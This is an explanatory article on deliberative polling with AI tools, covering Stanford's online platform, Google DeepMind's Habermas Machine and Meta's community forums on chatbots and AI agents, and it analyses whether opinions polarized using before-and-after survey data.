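Mirko Reul and colleagues ran another randomized comparison with in-person discussion in Nepal in May 2025, reported in *Nepalis Deliberate* (2026). On the platform, 268 people discussed agricultural policy in a 90-minute, audio-only session. In their account of the platform, Gelauff and colleagues write that the Finnish findings "mostly hold" in Nepal despite greater technical difficulties. Gelauff also co-wrote the Nepal report, so the platform's builders were partly testing their own work.

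The moderator in that trial also ran without its speaking prompts. From February 2025 to February 2026, a fault kept them from appearing on participants' screens, although the software logged them as shown. The fault affected the Nepal session and about a dozen other large events. If the platform still came close to in-person discussion, the queue, the timer and the list of arguments probably matter more than the prompts.

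### When a language model writes the group's view

Other researchers give AI a much larger role. The best-known system is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024). Each participant writes an opinion in private. A language model drafts statements meant to win the whole group's support, the participants rate and criticize them, and the model writes a revised version. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterward. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), by Tessler and colleagues, discusses how such mediation might support public deliberation more broadly. Dynamic Deliberation, from Stanford's separate Digital Economy Lab, also uses a language model to write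 consensus statements.

A written statement gives a group a tangible result, which the Stanford platform is not designed to provide. But writing one also brings back the search for agreement that Fishkin removed from his polls. In the 2024 study, support for the majority's position grew after the AI's mediation, which is close to what Sunstein would predict, although the revised statements reflected the minority's criticisms. Because the model also chooses the words, a slight slant in its phrasing could shift many groups in the same direction, and participants might mistake that slant for their own common ground.

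This risk is lower on the Stanford platform because its software writes nothing during the discussion except prompts from a prepared list. The platform's main risk is that its list of arguments could be slanted, since no human moderator is there to ask what is missing.

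## What happened to opinions when the public deliberated on AI?

In October 2023 Meta sponsored a deliberative poll on how AI chatbots should treat their users. People in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed the question on the Stanford platform over one weekend. Each country deliberated separately, so there were really four polls. They offer the best chance to check Sunstein's law against opinions about AI, because there was a control group and Stanford published average opinions before and after deliberation for nearly every proposal.

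### Who took part

The polling firm YouGov first interviewed about 4,000 people in each country, all from panels of volunteers who answer its surveys. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that 5,476 of them were interested in joining. The organizers invited 3,974 and put the other 1,502 in a control group, which answered the same two surveys but received no briefing.

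People were assigned to groups at random, but those invited to deliberate chose whether to attend. Only 39% of them took part, while 74% of the control group finished the second survey, so the participants were probably keener than the control group. The two groups' first answers were still very similar in three countries, but in Germany they differed significantly on 13 of 36 proposals. A Norwegian experiment on AI in the public sector, by Arnesen and colleagues (2024), avoided this problem because, as Gelauff and colleagues explain, it compared two groups that both deliberated, but on different topics.

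Published totals for Meta's forum vary, mostly because results reports normally leave out people who skipped a survey. Gelauff and colleagues count the 1,602 people the software put in at least one room. The Stanford report counts 1,545 participants. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the 1,529 who submitted both surveys.

The numbering of Meta's forums is just as inconsistent. Stanford's announcement of the 2023 results, *Navigating the Future of AI*, calls that forum the second, while the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that helped to design it, calls it the third because the team also counts a small pilot on climate misinformation. Dates are a safer way to identify the forums. The table follows Meta's list, except that the 2022 metaverse figure comes from Goyal and colleagues and the wearables forum comes from a separate Meta page.

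| Date | Subject | Countries | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Climate misinformation (pilot) | 5 | 257 |
| December 2022 | Bullying and harassment in the metaverse | 32 | 6,342 |
| October 2023 | AI chatbots | 4 | 1,545 |
| October 2024 | AI agents | 5 | 887 |
| November 2025 | AI agents, with other companies | 2 | 503 |
| November 2025 | AI wearables | 2 | 550 |

### Which opinions changed

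The 2023 agenda had 38 proposals on matters such as which sources chatbots should draw on, whether they should seem human, and whether people should be free to use them for romantic relationships. Participants rated most proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support).

The proposal that lost the most support would let chatbots use a person's past conversations without telling them. Average support for it fell in every country, by 0.7 to 1.1 points. Before the weekend, 44% of Americans favored it and 36% opposed it, but afterward 52% opposed it. The largest gains were all in Spain, including a 0.9-point gain for making chatbots as humanlike as possible, provided that users know.

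| Proposal | Country | Participants | Control group | Participants' movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations without telling the user | Brazil | 5.08 → 4.02 | 5.75 → 5.85 | Crossed the midpoint |
| Same | United States | 5.11 → 4.15 | 5.14 → 4.77 | Crossed the midpoint |
| Same | Germany | 4.14 → 3.23 | 4.43 → 3.98 | Outward |
| Use them if the user knows and can delete them | Spain | 7.32 → 8.15 | 7.33 → 7.17 | Outward |
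| Be as humanlike as possible if the user knows | Spain | 5.38 → 6.27 | 5.35 → 5.55 | Outward |
| Be as humanlike as possible even if the user doesn't know | Brazil | 3.94 → 3.32 | 4.50 → 4.41 | Outward |
| Allow any use, including romance, if users are informed | Germany | 3.77 → 4.31 | 4.83 → 4.76 | Inward |
| Draw on international organizations' views, even against local ones | Brazil | 7.49 → 6.77 | 7.31 → 7.14 | Inward |

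Chang and colleagues compared how the participants' and the control group's opinions changed on 36 proposals in each country. The difference was statistically significant in 30 of these 144 comparisons. Chance alone would produce about seven, so the forum did change opinions, but most comparisons showed no clear difference between the two groups.

Some of the apparent effects also come largely from changes in the control group. The largest effect in Germany, about one point, was on whether chatbots should rely mainly on sources from the user's own country. Participants' support rose by 0.48, while the control group's fell by 0.53 for no obvious reason.

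The comparison can't show what caused the changes either. Participants read a briefing, talked in small groups and heard experts, while the control group did none of these, so the comparison can't separate the effect of reading from that of talking. The share of Americans in the forum who had used ChatGPT or something similar also rose from 60% to 71% between the two surveys, and a few hours of use could change someone's opinion of chatbots as easily as a discussion could.

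### Did opinions go to extremes?

Results on the proposals in the table were mixed. Brazil's average fell from 5.08 to 4.02. This isn't group polarization, even though it looks like a move to an extreme, because the average began slightly on the favorable side and then moved against the proposal. The Spanish gains do fit Sunstein's law. So does the German fall on past conversations, although the control group also fell and the difference between them was not significant. The German result on romance is the clearest inward shift, but it may be partly mean reversion, because participants began a full point below the control group and some of that gap was probably chance.

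Selected examples could support either side, so it is better to count every average. The Stanford report covers 35 questions with a scale from 0 to 10, giving 140 national averages each for participants and controls. Under the rule used in the study of twenty-one polls, an average moves outward when it goes further in the direction it already leaned. By that rule, 95 of the participants' averages moved outward, compared with 68 of the control group's, or about half. The typical shift was small. On balance, participants' averages moved outward by 0.13 points and the control group's by almost nothing.

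This is weak evidence for Sunstein's law. The averages, like those from America in One Room, describe whole samples and not small groups. A more serious problem is that 116 of the 140 averages began above 5, so anything that made people warmer toward chatbots in general would look like group polarization. The share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact did rise, by 4 to 9 percentage points in every country. Of the 24 averages that began below 5, 14 moved outward and 10 inward, which is too few to settle the matter.

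Even a real outward shift in the average did not necessarily leave people more divided, because the variance can fall at the same time. This probably happened in Spain on the proposal to let chatbots use past conversations if users know about this and can delete the conversations. The average rose from 7.3 to 8.2, while the share opposed fell from 12% to 5%.

### Spread, softening and reshuffling

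Goyal and colleagues looked at the same forum, and at the much larger metaverse forum of 2022, with three other measures. The first is the percentage change in variance. The second is mean reversion, which they calculate as

mean reversion = −(correlation between a person's first answer and the change in that answer)

The score is high when people who gave high ratings at the start tend to lower them and people who gave low ratings tend to raise them. Two surveys filled in with random numbers would produce a score of about 0.71, so the score means little without a control group.

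The third measure is opinion mixing. Take any two participants and check whether the one who supported a proposal more strongly in the first survey still does so in the second. Kendall's rank correlation, written τ, does this for every possible pair:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) ÷ all pairs

A τ of 1 means that nobody has changed places, and a τ of 0 means that as many pairs have swapped as have kept their order. Goyal and colleagues chose this measure because it ignores any shift that everyone makes together. They argue that a group moving together toward the average looks like conformity, while people changing places suggests that individuals have reconsidered.

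| | 2023 participants | 2023 control group | 2022 participants | 2022 control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on which variance rose | 4 of 44 | 1 of 44 | 28 of 71 | 2 of 71 |
| Median change in variance | −9.3% | −5.8% | −4.0% | −6.8% |
| Median mean reversion | 0.564 | 0.526 | 0.591 | 0.582 |
| Median τ | 0.327 | 0.385 | 0.248 | 0.296 |

In 2023, participants' answers moved closer together on 40 of the 44 questions, as measured by variance, but in the metaverse forum variance rose on 28 of 71. People who only answered the survey twice converged more reliably than those who deliberated. Goyal and colleagues conclude that discussion can produce agreement on some issues and increase disagreement on others.

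The mixing result is the most consistent. Participants' τ was lower than the control group's on 41 of 44 questions in 2023 and 69 of 71 in 2022, meaning that more pairs swapped places among participants. But the difference was small. In 2023, about 34 of every 100 pairs swapped places among participants, compared with 31 in the control group, so most of the reshuffling happens even without deliberation.

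Opinions can also reshuffle without people reconsidering them. When opinions bunch together, a small random change can make two people swap places. That could explain part of the 2023 result, but not the 2022 result, when participants' opinions bunched less than the control group's and still reshuffled more. Goyal and colleagues also pool all the countries. If Spaniards come to like humanlike chatbots more and Germans come to like them less, many Spanish-German pairs will swap places even if the order within each country stays the same.

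Mean reversion was slightly higher among participants in both years, which Goyal and colleagues cautiously interpret as a softening of extreme views. The result partly repeats the mixing result, since people near the top of a scale who change places can mostly only move down. Mean reversion also measures movement toward the sample's average, which may not be the middle of the scale. If the average is 8, a person who moves from 5 to 7 counts as softening, although by Sunstein's standard they have moved away from the middle toward one side.

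None of the three measures tests Sunstein's law directly. If every member of a group moved one point further in the direction the group already leaned, the law would hold, but the variance would not change, τ would be 1 and the measure of mean reversion would not detect the shift. A direct test would apply the formula from the twenty-one polls to each small group. Goyal and colleagues do not report such a test.

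### What the talk predicted

To find out why opinions shift, Goyal and colleagues studied an earlier event on the platform, a 2021 discussion of electoral reform, climate and economic policy among 617 people at American colleges. They chose it because they could match each group's transcript to its members' survey answers. Language models rated how much each of 6,232 statements supported the proposal (0 to 2), how well it justified its point with examples, and how novel it was.

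Groups moved toward the side their members spoke up for. Where the average statement was one point more supportive, the group's opinion rose by about 1.6 points more on the 0-to-10 scale. Even people who said nothing on the topic shifted by about 1.2 points. The link was stronger when speakers backed their views with examples, but novelty made no detectable difference.

This result partly supports Sunstein. He expected groups to follow the balance of what their members say. But in his account of the argument pool, people shift because they hear arguments that are new to them, so novelty should matter. The model may have rated novelty badly, or hearing several people support a proposal may be persuasive in itself, which is closer to his social explanation.

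The study can't show that the talk caused the shifts. It had no control group, and any members already convinced by the briefing would both speak in favor and change their answers. The ratings are also rough. When four people labeled 40 of the statements for support or opposition, they all agreed on only 15, though the model matched their consensus at least as well as a typical person did.

### Later deliberations on AI

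In October 2024 Meta and Stanford held a deliberation on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user, with participants from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary by Stanford's Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law (CDDRL), reports that participants preferred agents that ask before remembering their habits and are open about the tasks they complete. Deliberation made participants less likely to find proactive agents intrusive and less likely to believe that AI will make people feel less lonely. The claim about loneliness had gained support in all four countries that took part in the deliberation a year earlier.

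Two forums in India and the United States followed in November 2025. According to Stanford's announcement *People Shaping AI*, participants in the forum on AI agents favored them for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance, but became more open if the user had to approve each final action. The other forum covered smart glasses and similar devices. According to Meta's *2025 Community Forum on Wearables*, American participants wanted individuals to decide how people use these devices in public, while Indian participants slightly preferred the government to decide. Gelauff and colleagues list frontier AI (the most advanced systems) as a second topic of that event, but Meta's summary covers only wearables. The Stanford and Meta summaries give final preferences but no averages from before and after deliberation, so we can't tell from them whether opinions became more extreme.

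Governments and public bodies have also used the platform for deliberations on AI. Gelauff and colleagues list one in Taiwan on AI regulation in March 2024, with 468 people, and one in Brazil on AI in public legal aid in December 2025, with 226. Stanford planned another forum on AI agents for 2026, with more companies.

### What the companies did with the answers

Meta says the 2022 forum directly influenced its decision to offer "mute assist," a form of automatic speech detection, to people who build virtual worlds on its platform. Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* says the chatbot forum informed the company's strategy on chatbot memory and helped a design team choose a more neutral default for AI agents. The report cites an "overwhelming consensus" that chatbots should use past conversations as long as people know about it.

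Between 67% and 78% of participants in each country already favored the idea before the weekend, so Meta would have learned much the same from an ordinary survey. Deliberation changed opinions more on the proposal to use conversations without telling people. American participants were divided on it beforehand and mostly opposed to it afterward.

Meta's first account of the results was also more positive than the data. In *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, Broxmeyer wrote for the company that support for using past conversations, with the user's knowledge, rose through deliberation. Average support rose in Spain, barely rose in the United States, and fell slightly in Brazil and Germany. She also wrote that participants' perspectives changed "by as much as 20.5%" on some questions. In Stanford's tables, that figure is the increase in the share of German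 participants who correctly answered a quiz question about what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate.

The main criticism is that Meta chooses the questions and isn't bound by the answers. Democracy Technologies, an outlet that observed the 2023 forum, reports that Meta's AI and governance teams set the topics with Stanford. Canning Malkin, a researcher on citizens' assemblies, told the outlet that agenda-setting raises the question of who really has power. Many of the 2023 proposals came in pairs that differed only in whether the user was informed, so it is not surprising that consent emerged as the public's main concern.

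Meta had also made no promise in advance about what it would do with the results, and Democracy Technologies found that some participants were unsure why anyone was consulting them. Governments often ignore citizens' recommendations too, but voters can punish them for it. Kris Rose of Meta called the concern "a fair question" and said the company's commitment was "very real."

Stanford and Meta have since offered more than assurances. When Stanford announced the 2024 results, it said that Meta would publish more about how it used the findings, that the lab would report back to past participants, and that Meta was supporting independent researchers to analyze the data. An outside advisory committee had already vetted the 2023 briefing, and the 2025 wearables forum did ask who should make the rules. Democracy Technologies had suggested that Meta go further and commit to a specific response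 before the next forum. Without that commitment, Meta can still act only on the answers it likes, even if it later publishes what it did.
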